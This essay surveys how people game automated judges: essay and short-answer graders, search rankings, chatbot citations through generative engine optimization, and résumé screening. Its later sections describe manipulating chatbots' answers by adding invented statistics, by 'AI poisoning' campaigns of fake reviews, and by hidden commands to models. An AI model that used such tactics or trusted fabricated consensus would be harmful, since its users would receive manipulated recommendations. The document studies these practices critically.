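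These results are encouraging about padding but less so about templates. They come from employees of the company that runs the test, and the test is designed to ignore writing quality. A system that scores writing can't ignore vocabulary and sentence structure as completely, because they are part of what it has to measure.

Automated graders of short factual answers can also be gamed. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, a 2025 paper, tested a grader called ACTA with artificial answers that imitated three gaming strategies. Before any retraining to resist these strategies, ACTA marked 6.1%, 18.9% or 43.5% of the answers correct, depending on the strategy. The most successful strategy was to list as many plausible answers as possible, which a student with partial knowledge could easily do. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026), LLM graders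 that compared each answer with a reference answer resisted gaming better. With one exception, answers written to game them scored lower than ordinary ones. However, the examinees were AI models, and an essay question has no reference answer.

### Does coaching also teach students to write?

Defenders of coaching can point out that e-rater's model essay has an introduction, supported points and a conclusion because teachers ask for them. A student who used to write one shapeless paragraph and learns to support each claim will get a higher score and write a better essay. By the definitions used here, that is improvement, even if the student did it only for the software.

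Paul Deane made a related case for fluency in 2013, arguing that students who can produce long paragraphs without strain have more attention left for their argument. Perelman replies that much of the supporting research involved schoolchildren writing for 12 or 15 minutes, and that later work dealt mainly with the demands of spelling and handwriting. That makes the research weaker evidence about candidates typing a graduate admissions essay, though it doesn't show that fluency is useless to them.

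The defence works only for some kinds of coaching. Practice in planning and supporting an argument helps a student with the next topic and with later coursework. But a student can reuse a memorised template, with gaps for the topic, on every test without learning to plan anything. We can't tell the two kinds apart by test scores, because both may raise them. It would be better to coach some students and not others, then have people grade coursework from both groups.

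Coaching in structure may also hurt students who already write well. The five-paragraph model gives no credit for a fourth main point, and in 2001 e-rater underrated some essays that moved subtly from one idea to the next. A strong writer who learns what the software rewards may drop the fourth point and the subtle transitions.

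## Writing web pages for search rankings

Search engine optimization (SEO) means shaping web pages so that they rank higher in search results. Since the 1990s, search engines and writers have repeatedly adapted to each other. A search engine ranks pages by some signal, writers learn to produce that signal, the engine changes its rule, and writers study the new one. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when ETS added filters for repeated paragraphs, but a testing company can also send a doubtful essay to a second person. A search engine handles too many pages to do that, and a high ranking can bring in money every day it lasts.

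In *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*, Google defines spam as techniques that imitate the signals of a good page without providing the quality those signals are meant to indicate. This is very close to the definition of gaming used here. Because such signals can be imitated, search engines keep looking for ones that are harder to imitate.

### Repeating the keywords

Early search engines matched the words in a query against the words on each page. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page complained that this returned too many poor matches. They had seen a major engine return a page with only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks" for the query "Bill Clinton". A standard method of the time favoured the page whose word counts most resembled the query, so a page with little text beyond the query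 words could rank first.

Keyword stuffing is the easiest way to exploit a word count. The writer adds words that a machine will match but that give a human reader no more information. Google's current spam policies include a sample that uses "app store credit" or its plural four times in four sentences. Other stuffed pages list every city where a business hopes to find customers. Some writers hide the extra words from visitors, such as by putting white text on a white background. Brin and Page wrote that search engines had largely failed to make use of metadata because people abused any text that visitors couldn't see.

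One countermeasure is to give each repetition of a word less credit than the last, as in BM25, a formula from the 1990s that researchers still use as a baseline. On a page of average length, a word that appears *f* times gets credit in proportion to 2.2*f* / (*f* + 1.2), at a common setting. One mention is worth 1, ten mentions are worth 1.96, and the total always stays below 2.2. With such a formula, writers gain more by covering many phrases than by repeating one. Some make a separate, nearly identical page for each city or each version of a query, which Google's policies now prohibit as "doorway abuse".

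### Collecting links

Google's founders wanted a signal that writers couldn't simply type onto their own pages. Their PageRank formula scores a page by the links that point to it, on the theory that people link to pages worth visiting. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, then

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

In PageRank, a link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and each page divides its influence among all the pages it links to. Brin and Page usually set the damping factor, d, to 0.85, which gives every page a score of at least 0.15.

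Because every page gets 0.15 even if nobody links to it, people can create pages to inflate another page's score. Suppose someone creates a page that has no incoming links and links only to the page they want to promote. It passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. A hundred such pages pass on nearly 13, on a scale where the average score is at most 1.

Brin and Page described a variation of PageRank that gives the starting score only to a chosen page or group of pages. New pages would then have no score to pass on unless a trail of links led to them from the chosen group. Brin and Page thought this could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". But people could still get links from pages that already had a good score, and they bought such links, traded them and left them in the comment sections of other people's sites.

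Google used the wording of a link as a description of the page it led to, so people running link schemes put keywords into their links and wrote articles just to hold them. One sample in Google's policies tells readers who want a wedding that "you will have to pick the best ring", then mentions flowers and a dress. Another is a friendly forum comment signed "paul's pizza san diego pizza best pizza san diego".

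Google allows paid links if a tag in the page's code marks them as paid or withholds ranking credit. In 2012 it launched an update, later known as Penguin, to demote sites that broke its spam rules. Another way to get links is to buy a lapsed web address that other sites still link to. In 2024 Google banned this practice if the new owner's main purpose is to lift low-value pages in the rankings. Its examples include casino content on a former elementary school's site.

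No formula can determine why someone linked to a page, so a campaign like Dan Savage's against Rick Santorum is hard to classify. Gillespie argues that search engines must distinguish genuine participation from tactical imitations of it, and that drawing that distinction is implicitly a political decision.

### Content farms and Panda

Content farms matched queries without keyword stuffing by looking up what people often searched for and having someone write an article about it. The Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes 'low-quality' websites in search overhaul* (2011) reported that the company Demand Media produced thousands of articles a day this way. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (2011) gave the how-to site eHow as an example. Such an article could be grammatical and on topic but tell readers almost nothing new.

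Google responded in February 2011 with an update called Panda. Its announcement, *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries and aimed to demote sites that copied others or added little value for users. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language users worldwide and began, in some cases, to use data on which sites people had blocked. The April change affected about 2% of American queries. *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that Panda affected 6% to 9% of queries in most other languages.

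These percentages show how many searches changed, not how much better the results became. Google said its own evaluations showed an improvement.

A writer who hears that Google demotes shallow pages can do more research or add more words. Adding words takes less work, and it may have helped produce the long pages that people complain about now.

### Recipes, headlines and questions

The best-known complaint about pages written for search rankings concerns recipes. Someone who wants to know how much flour to use has to scroll past a childhood memory, a history of pancakes and a section on why readers will love the recipe. Writers may add this material because they think longer pages rank higher, but longer pages also have room for more advertisements, and some food writers like telling stories.

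The change in headlines is easier to defend because it can also make them clearer to readers. A newspaper could print "A bridge too far gone" above a photograph of the bridge, but someone who sees that headline in a list of search results can't tell which bridge it is or what happened to it. "Why is the Elm Street bridge closed?" identifies the bridge and the closure in words that a local driver might type.

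Subheadings phrased as questions can help in the same way if readers have those questions. In a pancake recipe, the subheading "What is a pancake?" probably helps the page's search ranking more than it helps the cook.

We can't tell how much search engines have shaped the writing on web pages just by looking at the pages. Lewandowski and Schultheiß (2022), in *Public awareness and attitudes towards search engine optimization*, note that people assume SEO produces vast amounts of low-quality content, and are surprised by how little research exists on its effects, given the money involved. A good study would compare the same sites before and after their owners learned of a ranking change, and include similar sites whose owners ignored it.

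### A year of product reviews

In August 2022, Google launched its "helpful content" system to demote pages that seemed to be made for search engines instead of people. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann et al., 2024) measured what search engines returned for product reviews over the following year. Many such reviews contain affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader clicks through or buys something, so the site has a reason to seek a high rank whether or not its advice is good.

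The researchers compiled 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this first on 24 August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. For comparison, they ran the queries through ChatNoir, a research engine that uses BM25 on a fixed collection of popular web pages. They also sorted the most frequent sites into types, including "review farms", which mass-produce low-effort product lists, and outright spam.

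| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Frequent sites that were review farms or spam |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 11 of 45 |
| Bing | 42% | 23 of 62 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 28 of 62 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 4 of 30 |

Only 2.35% of pages in ChatNoir's whole collection had affiliate links, but this is a poor baseline for judging the commercial engines, because most web pages aren't reviews and someone who searches for the best headphones presumably wants one. Reviews made up 39% of ChatNoir's results, compared with 54% of Google's. The shares in the table don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the majority of all search results use affiliate marketing.

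On average, higher-ranked pages were longer, had more headings for the amount of text, used simpler and more repetitive language, and had more affiliate links. The correlations are very strong, such as −.98 between length and rank (negative because the top rank is 1). But the researchers calculated them from the average page at each rank, which hides most of the variation between pages. They acknowledge that their measures can't predict an individual page's rank.

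Contrary to the usual picture of keyword stuffing, the words in a page's headings appeared less often in the rest of its text on higher-ranked pages. After reading some of the pages, Bevendorff and colleagues suspected that the headings had become more generic and the text had shrunk to a little filler under each product.

Google's updates had an effect. Several spam sites disappeared after the helpful content update of August 2022 and a product-review update in September, though the researchers collected no data between the two, so they can't separate their effects. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages dropped after some updates, then gradually rose again. The researchers describe a constant struggle in which Google's gains were mostly short-lived. Still, they thought Google's results had less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing's results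 improved more, but they had been worse to begin with.

They were less positive about the writing. The ratio of different words to total words fell during the year in all three engines' results, which they took as a sign that quality might not have improved. This ratio also falls when texts get longer, because longer texts repeat common words, so the drop alone doesn't show that the writing got worse.

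The study covers about a year of one kind of search in English. It doesn't establish whether Google was better in 2015, or whether long pages rank well because of their length, because they are more useful, or because large sites with many links publish them. It also didn't test whether readers bought better products. Even so, it is much better evidence than complaints on social media, and it shows that commercial, formulaic pages ranked well in searches where readers most needed disinterested advice.

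### From automation to purpose

Google used to prohibit "automatically generated content". *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) reports that John Mueller, a Google employee, said in April 2022 that this included text written by machine-learning tools. Ten months later, after the release of ChatGPT, Google said that using AI was acceptable unless the primary purpose was to manipulate rankings.

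Rijo also describes what the marketer Jake Ward called an "SEO heist". Late in 2023, Ward said he had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a site that teaches people to use spreadsheets, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. He claimed 3.6 million visits. But Causal's traffic fell from roughly 610,000 visits in early October to 190,000 by mid-December. We don't know how much of that drop Google caused, but if it did cause it, its older rules were already strong enough to do so.

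In March 2024, Google replaced its rule about automation with one against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that it was no longer always clear whether low-quality text came from a machine. The new rule applies whether a language model or human writers produce the pages. Google also stopped relying on a single system to judge helpfulness and built that judgment into its main ranking systems, so writers no longer had one system to study.

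A rule about purpose is harder to evade by changing tools, but Google has to infer purpose from signs such as copied material and a lack of value to readers. According to Rijo, Google has never published how many pages count as too many. This prevents spammers from staying just under a limit but also leaves honest publishers unsure whether they comply.

In *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), Google predicted that the March update and its earlier work would together cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40%, and it later reported 45%. Google doesn't explain in the post how it measured the reduction, so outsiders can't check the figure. Repeating the study by Bevendorff and colleagues, whose data end before the policy began, would be a better test.

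### Enforcement since 2024

Google enforces the policy with automated systems and with "manual actions", in which a person reviews a site and Google notifies its owner. It also releases batches of changes called spam updates. The June 2026 update was the second of the year (Southern, 2026, *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update*), and others followed in August and September. The September update took two weeks to roll out, compared with about two days for the previous few (Schwartz, 2026, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*).

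Reports collected by Montti (2026) in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* suggest that Google's August 2026 spam update hit mass-produced AI text. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026) discusses four affected sites, whose problems included AI-generated content and pages that offered little beyond affiliate links. Gabe sells help to sites that have lost traffic, and four cases can't show how often the update caught the right pages or how many it missed. Schwartz (2026), in *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, warned of possible "collateral damage" to innocent sites.

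Another policy from 2024 targets what Google calls site reputation abuse, in which a company places a page on another site to benefit from that site's ranking. For example, a casino company might pay a highly ranked medical site to host a page called "best casinos". Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are an ordinary source of income, and the European Commission began to investigate in November 2025. To settle the case, Google stopped applying manual demotions under this policy to searches in the European Economic Area on 30 August 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*.

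In that area, Google may now treat the casino page as separate from the medical site and rank it on its own merits. The page then loses the advantage it borrowed from the medical site but isn't penalized. Elsewhere it can still receive a manual demotion, so its rank may depend on the searcher's location. Google's policies now also cover attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers.

### When optimization helps readers

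Much SEO is good practice. In *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Google said SEO can make pages easier to find and sites faster and more usable, and it recommended using ordinary words instead of "industry jargon that normal people will never type". If a hospital changes a page's title from "Myocardial infarction" to "Heart attack", the page may rank higher for the words patients use, and patients will understand it better, even if the hospital only wanted more visitors.

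Hiding text on a web page can be honest or dishonest, depending on whom it serves. Google allows hidden text that helps people who use screen readers, such as a description of a photograph, but prohibits hidden text meant only to manipulate rankings, such as a list of cities.

Optimized pages are not necessarily better. In *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?* (Schultheiß, 2023), 61 people, including experts in assessing health information, judged health-related web pages and rated the expertise of pages without SEO more highly. This gives a reason to worry that an optimized page could outrank a better one. It doesn't show that SEO made the other pages worse, because drug companies are more likely to optimize than government bodies, and participants said that the pages without SEO looked more competent and reputable.

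*Driving the Herd* (2021) points out that publishers who respond to rankings can harm the search system as a whole without lowering the quality of any single page. If ten sites rewrite their guides to resemble the top result, each guide may be good, but a reader who opens a second one learns less from it.

Malte Ziewitz studied SEO consultants in the United Kingdom, in research that Kozlowska (2021) summarises in *Rethinking Gaming*. He found that the boundary between good and bad optimization kept shifting, and that Google left consultants to handle much of the moral ambiguity. They had to work out what was ethical while trying to raise their clients' rankings. For example, the same paid link can be legitimate advertising or spam depending on a tag that readers never see.

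## Writing to be cited by chatbots

Someone who asks a chatbot which headphones to buy gets a written answer with a few links and may never open them. Website owners therefore want the chatbot to use and name their pages. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping text so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it in their answers.

A search ranker orders pages without changing their text. A chatbot also selects passages and rewrites them, so a page has to get through several stages before any of it reaches the user, and a change that helps at one stage can hurt at another.

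### From search to citation

For a web page to be cited, the chatbot first has to search the web, which it may not do because it can answer many questions from what it learned in training. If it searches, a fast program called a retriever pulls perhaps a hundred candidates from a large index. A slower model, the reranker, compares each candidate with the question and moves the best to the top. Only the top few go into the LLM's context, the text it has available when it writes. The LLM then writes an answer and cites sources for some of its claims.

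*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) summarises a process that begins when Google gives the model snippets from ordinary ranked results. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". It writes its answer from what it found and links to pages that support the answer. Google's systems also consider page layout and the diversity of sources when they choose which links to show, so a page could support the answer and still not get a visible link.

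Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(chatbot searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved)

Suppose the chatbot always searches, retrieves a page half the time, and cites it in 40% of those cases. The page then has a 20% chance of being cited. Its owner rewrites it in a more expert style, which raises the citation rate after retrieval to 50%. But the rewrite also removes some of the words people type, so retrieval drops to 36% and the overall chance of citation falls to 18%. An experiment that began with the page already in the LLM's context would measure only the rise from 40% to 50%.

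In an audit that Martinez describes, ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8% of runs, so rewriting a web page couldn't have earned the page a citation in those runs.

### Five sources and nine rewrites

In *GEO* (2023, published at a conference in 2024), Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues named the practice and reported its founding experiment. For each of 1,000 test queries, they had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations from the top five Google results. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, and generated the answer again. They tried nine rewriting strategies. Some changed only the style, while others added material such as quotations or statistics.

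The researchers mainly measured a source's share of the answer, giving more weight to earlier sentences. Each sentence that cites the source adds its word count multiplied by e^(−p/n) to the source's score, where p is the sentence's position and n is the number of sentences in the answer, so a sentence at the end counts a little over a third as much as one at the start. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the five sources' shares add up to 100%.

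| Rewriting strategy | Position-weighted share (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | – |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Make more fluent | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify | 22.0 | +14% |
| Sound authoritative | 21.3 | +10% |
| Use unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Stuff with keywords | 17.7 | −8% |

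The paper's claim that GEO can raise visibility "by up to 40%" comes from adding quotations, which raised a page's share by 7.9 percentage points, or 41% of its starting share. This was the best result among nine methods, on the more favourable of two main measures. On the other measure, in which GPT-3.5 rated qualities such as relevance and prominence, the best gain was 28%. All five pages were in the chatbot's context from the start, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how likely a chatbot is to find a page. It also doesn't measure how many people will visit the page.

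People who repeat the founding results sometimes misreport them. *Algorithmic Trust and Compliance* (2026), a paper on British online gambling companies, attributes the 40% gain to citing sources and reports a 3% gain for keyword stuffing.

Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five sources at once. Adding references raised the fifth-ranked page's share by 115% and cut the top-ranked page's share by 30%. They saw this as a chance for small sites to compete with large ones. Because the measure is a share, a page can gain only if others lose.

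More seriously, the experiment didn't require the additions to be true. In one of the paper's examples, on whether robots should replace human workers, the rewritten passage includes "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" without a source. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Adding a real statistic could count as an improvement because it would be useful to the chatbot's user, but adding an invented one would be gaming the system. The user would also find an invented statistic harder to catch in a chatbot's summary than on the original page.

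The researchers repeated part of the test on Perplexity, a commercial chatbot that searches the web. Quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 21.9. But according to Martinez, they uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

### Most rewrites do little

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested similar strategies on more than 1,900 queries in six domains. Three domains involved recommending products (retail goods, video games and books) and three involved answering questions (from the web, news and debates). The researchers checked whether rewriting a document made an LLM cite it earlier in its answer. They also added two methods of their own, one that combined the earlier strategies and one that put a summary at the top of the document to guide the LLM.

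Only three of 54 combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendation and all from the two new methods. The largest gain, from adding summaries to retail products, averaged 0.36 places. Even in that case, 61% of products didn't move and 12.8% moved down. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method gave a significant gain, and all of them moved retail products down on average.

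Reordering the documents worked much better than rewriting them. Putting a document first in the LLM's context raised it by an average of 2.77 places for retail products and 0.87 for web questions. In a real system, the search ranking largely determines that order, so ordinary SEO still matters.

Puerto and colleagues are partly right to attribute the conflict with the founding study to that study's choice of measure. Adding a quotation to a page might increase the space an answer gives it from two sentences to three without getting it cited any earlier. But they also wrongly say that the founding study's position-weighted scores show a general decrease. Those scores are slightly lower than the plain word counts, but eight of the nine strategies still scored higher than the unaltered pages.

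The gains in *C-SEO Bench* also shrank as more of the competing documents used the same method, and approached zero when all of them did. This is partly because a document can move up a list only if another moves down. A shop that pays for a GEO method should therefore expect less from it if its rivals buy the same one.

### When a rewritten page disappears from the search

Most GEO experiments keep the set of retrieved pages fixed, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out. To include retrieval and reranking, Kim, Jeong and colleagues built a search system over 171,003 web pages for *SAGEO Arena* (2026). It used the word-matching formula BM25 to retrieve pages, a separate reranker to reorder them, and GPT-5 mini to write the answers. For each query, they chose a page that had reached GPT-5 mini and used a model to rewrite it without seeing the query. They then put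 the rewritten page back in the index and ran the search again.

On average, rewriting the body text hurt a page's chances at every stage. The share of pages in the retriever's top 20 fell from 58% to 53%. After reranking, 16% of the pages had dropped out of the top ten, which meant GPT-5 mini never received them. The share of pages it cited fell from 50% to 47%. Some rewrites replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" with "somnolence", a word few people with insomnia search for.

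The worst results came from AutoGEO, a system that learns what an AI search engine prefers and rewrites pages to match. *What Generative Search Engines like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* introduced the system, and Martinez lists an average visibility gain of about 36% for it when five pages are already in the context. But in *SAGEO Arena*, it cut the share of pages cited from 50% to 39% because its long rewrites diluted the words the retriever uses to find matches.

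The experiment probably overstates the damage. When a retriever that compares meanings replaced BM25, which depends on exact words, the average loss at the first stage fell from 9% to 2%, and AutoGEO's fell from 36% to 2%. Every page in the test had also started in the reranker's top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out but couldn't bring one in. Some pages would have dropped out by chance even after a harmless change. Rewriting for fluency alone was about the mildest strategy in the test, and 9% of pages dropped out after it.

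When the researchers rewrote only the titles, summaries, headings and machine-readable labels, the share of pages in the retriever's top 20 rose to 71%, but the share cited rose only to 52%, because GPT-5 mini drew most of its evidence from the body text. The best method used a different tactic for each stage. It put important names and numbers in the titles and summaries, stated the main claim at the start of the body, and gave each statement its own evidence. GPT-5 mini then cited 58% of the pages.

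Kim and colleagues also compared three models as rewriters. Llama 3.3 produced short pages full of keywords, averaging 296 words, and won most often at retrieval. GPT-5 mini's versions averaged 782 words and won 73% of the comparisons at the citation stage, while Llama's won 7%. For a query about useful shortcuts in the text editor Vim, Llama's page began with an unrelated introduction, while GPT-5 mini's listed the shortcuts, which a human reader would presumably prefer too. In this case the later stages favoured a real improvement over keyword stuffing. However, GPT-5 mini was also the judge, which may have helped its own rewrites.

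### What the evidence supports in practice

In the studies Martinez reviewed, chatbots most consistently cite pages that answer the question and appear high in the LLM's context. In one experiment with 252,000 trials, explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting alone had little effect. Martinez recommends writing a relevant, verifiable and clearly organised page that search engines can retrieve, which is advice a good editor might have given before chatbots existed.

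Citations in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are hard for writers to track because they change often and don't closely follow the ordinary rankings. Google says in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* that the summaries present information "backed up by top web results", but in an audit that Martinez cites, 53% of the domains in them were not among the top ten ordinary results for the query, and 27% were not in the top 100. Query fan-out may explain some of this, because a page can rank highly for a related search that the user never typed. Over two months, only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews stayed the same, compared with 45% of ordinary results, so a company that checks its visibility only once may mostly be measuring luck.

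Evidence that GEO brings visitors is thin. Martinez describes a website that optimised some of its pages and saw its visits from ChatGPT grow 5.7-fold. But visits to the unoptimised pages grew 3.5-fold, since more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for that growth, the researchers estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.82. They couldn't rule out coincidence with a placebo test, which checked for similar jumps at times when nothing had changed.

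A citation doesn't always help the reader, either. In a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, so a page can be cited for a claim it doesn't contain.

### Text for bots and rules for chatbots

Some site owners write text mainly for bots. Under a proposed convention called llms.txt, a site publishes a plain-text guide to its contents for language models. *C-SEO Bench* tested summaries inspired by this convention, and they had the best results in the study, though only for products.

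Site owners also add structured data, which is code that labels things such as a product's name and price. *Google Shows How Structured Data Reaches AI Mode Answers* (Southern, 2026) reports on a Google slide about AI Mode, the company's conversational search service. According to the slide, Google first uses the labels to build its index of people, products and other entities, and AI Mode doesn't read the raw code when it answers a question. The labels may still help through the index, though site owners may hope that a chatbot will read them directly.

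Google has also been advising people directly. In November 2026 it told marketing chiefs to stop publishing "Top 10" lists (Southern, 2026, *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*). In early December it made its guidance on AI search more practical, according to Montti (2026) in *Google Updates Guidance On AI SEO With More Actionable Advice*. Google also merged some older documents and described new click data in Search Console, its reporting tool for site owners (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*). Better click data would help both honest writers and spammers learn what works.

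Google may struggle to enforce its ban on manipulating AI answers. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why manipulation is difficult to stop at the source. One likely difficulty is that a false claim repeated on twenty websites can look like independent confirmation. Google can demote a spammer's own site, but the same claim may also appear in forums and reviews on legitimate sites.

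GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* describes how a March 2026 television programme by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, exposed an "AI poisoning" industry that flooded the internet with fake reviews and endorsements to influence chatbots' recommendations. China's laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer protection already cover much of this activity.

Trade associations then wrote voluntary standards for GEO companies. According to Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026), the standards set rules on visibility measurement, contracts, pricing and manipulation. One took effect on 1 July and another on 12 August. The July standard classifies violations as ordinary, serious or major, according to Jinri Redian's *Building a New Compliance Ecosystem for AI Marketing* (2026).

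The standards haven't made it much easier for customers to tell whether GEO works. Guangzhou Guanghe Future AI, a GEO company, complains in *From "Who Set the Standards" to "Do the Standards Work"* (2026) that the standards explain how to do the work but not what counts as success. Sellers advertise percentage gains without giving a starting figure, or calculate the same measure in different ways. The company has its own services to sell, but the complaint is fair.

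The website of Xinhua, China's state news agency, sells GEO services too. *Smart Ecosystem, Lasting Trust* (Wu, 2026), an article on that website, reports that a car company reached 98% on two measures of visibility and recommendation, but doesn't explain how the figures were calculated. At the event it covers, the head of the China Advertising Association said that AI systems give high weight to text from central state media. The website's services include distributing clients' material through authoritative sources. If a chatbot then cites such a source, its user may not know that a company paid for the text to appear there.

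Martinez proposes four tests for separating optimisation from manipulation. The rewritten text must keep the original facts and qualifications, its evidence must be genuine, it must inform people instead of giving hidden commands to the model, and it must disclose any commercial interest. In one experiment he describes, covert manipulation raised the rate at which chatbots recommended a fictitious camera from 34% to 59.4%. He warns that a strict filter against promotion could penalise small businesses that describe their products honestly.

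These tests are stricter than the definition of gaming used here, which depends only on whether the text became more useful. A company could publish an accurate and helpful guide to headphones but hide that it makes one of the models covered. The guide might be more useful than the company's previous page and still fail the fourth test.

### Writing for models that do not exist yet

Text can also reach a chatbot through training. A page that a chatbot retrieves affects one answer, but text in the training data might slightly change how a future model answers everyone. Some writers now write with those future models in mind.

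The economist Tyler Cowen has said that he writes partly for AI readers. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that writing online was a way of voting on what future AI would be like, because models learn by predicting text people have written.

The blogger Scott Alexander was more doubtful in his 2025 essay *Writing for the AIs*. He distinguished three aims: teaching AI what the writer knows, persuading it of the writer's beliefs, and leaving enough text for it to imitate or recreate the writer. He doubted persuasion mainly because an essay would have to matter among millions of Reddit comments and thousands of journal articles. It would also have to reach a model clever enough to follow the argument but not clever enough to work out the answer itself.

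After a model has learned from web text, AI companies also train it further to shape how it responds. That could weaken the influence of any one essay, especially on questions of value, where companies have their own views about what a model should say. An essay has a better chance of influencing the model if it records facts nobody else has written down, because no other text in the training data can supply them.

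Even if a model has learned about something, it may not mention it. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when asked about them by name. When the researchers asked for suggestions without naming a product, the startups' products appeared in the answers to only 3.32% of queries. A writer could likewise find that a model can summarise her argument on request but never uses it when someone asks about the subject.

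A writer who hopes to influence future models would struggle to find out whether her essay had changed anything, since she can't train one large model with it and another without it. Until someone runs that experiment, such writers must rely almost entirely on their beliefs about what models will absorb. Writing for models may do human readers little harm, since a writer who wants a model to understand her has reason to explain her assumptions and define her terms.

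## Résumés written for software and for people

Software usually processes a résumé first, and a recruiter may open it later. A clear account of relevant experience should suit both, but a recruiter also notices boasting and tires of repetition, which software that matches keywords does not. Most applicants try to satisfy both with one text. Some also hide text in the file that only the software is supposed to find.

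### What an applicant tracking system does

An applicant tracking system (ATS) stores, searches and sometimes ranks job applications. It also parses résumés, which means extracting their text and sorting it into database fields such as employer, job title and degree. CIO's 2012 article *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems* describes a test in which the research firm Bersin & Associates wrote a perfect résumé for a clinical scientist's job and submitted it to Taleo, a leading ATS. Taleo lost one of the candidate's previous jobs because the date came before the employer's name. It also missed several degrees and gave the résumé a relevance score of only 43%.

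Recruiters can then search the database. WashU's *8 Things You Need To Know About Applicant Tracking Systems* (2022) gives the example query "Administrative Assistant AND data entry AND payroll". A strict search like that would miss an applicant who wrote "wages" instead of "payroll", even one with ten years of payroll experience.

Many systems also rank applicants. *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025) reports that older systems compared the keywords in a résumé with those in the job description, while some newer ones use AI to look for evidence of whatever the recruiter wants. A system called Ashby can infer communication skills from a résumé that mentions leading meetings, so the applicant doesn't need that exact phrase.

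Employers also ask knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The wrong answer can trigger a rejection email within minutes, and no change to the résumé would prevent it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), doesn't count this as an automated decision. Its *Key findings* explain that the software only applies a fixed rule and doesn't evaluate the candidate.

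### Where the 75% figure came from

Job seekers often hear that résumé-screening software rejects 75% of applications before a person sees them. Assaf (2020), in *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer*, traced the figure from a résumé-writing company to Forbes, which gave no source, and then through other sites to Preptel, a firm that sold help getting past the software. Preptel had closed in August 2013, and Assaf found no study behind its number.

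CIO printed the figure in vaguer words while Preptel was still in business, reporting that the systems "kill 75 percent of candidates' chances of landing an interview", which could be true even if a person sees the résumé. In a March 2012 press release carried by RecruitingDaily's *How to Beat the Automated Resume Screening System and Get Hired* (2012), Preptel's president gave the average applicant a 4 to 5 percent chance of a "hit". Fortune (2014) repeated Preptel's list of recommended typefaces a year after the firm closed.

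Another popular figure misstates a real survey result. As HR Dive reported, 88% of employers told Harvard Business School and Accenture that their hiring process rejected qualified, high-skilled candidates who didn't match the criteria exactly. SelectLeaders, a job site, turned this into a claim that the software excluded 88% of qualified candidates. But the 88% is a share of employers, and it could include some who knew of only a few such cases.

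The Wall Street Journal's *Your Resume vs. Oblivion* (2012) cites an estimate by John Sullivan, a management professor, that systems at many large companies screened out about half of all résumés. It also reports that most recruiters thought at least half of job hunters lacked the basic qualifications, so a system that screened out half wasn't necessarily losing good candidates.

### Rejected or never opened

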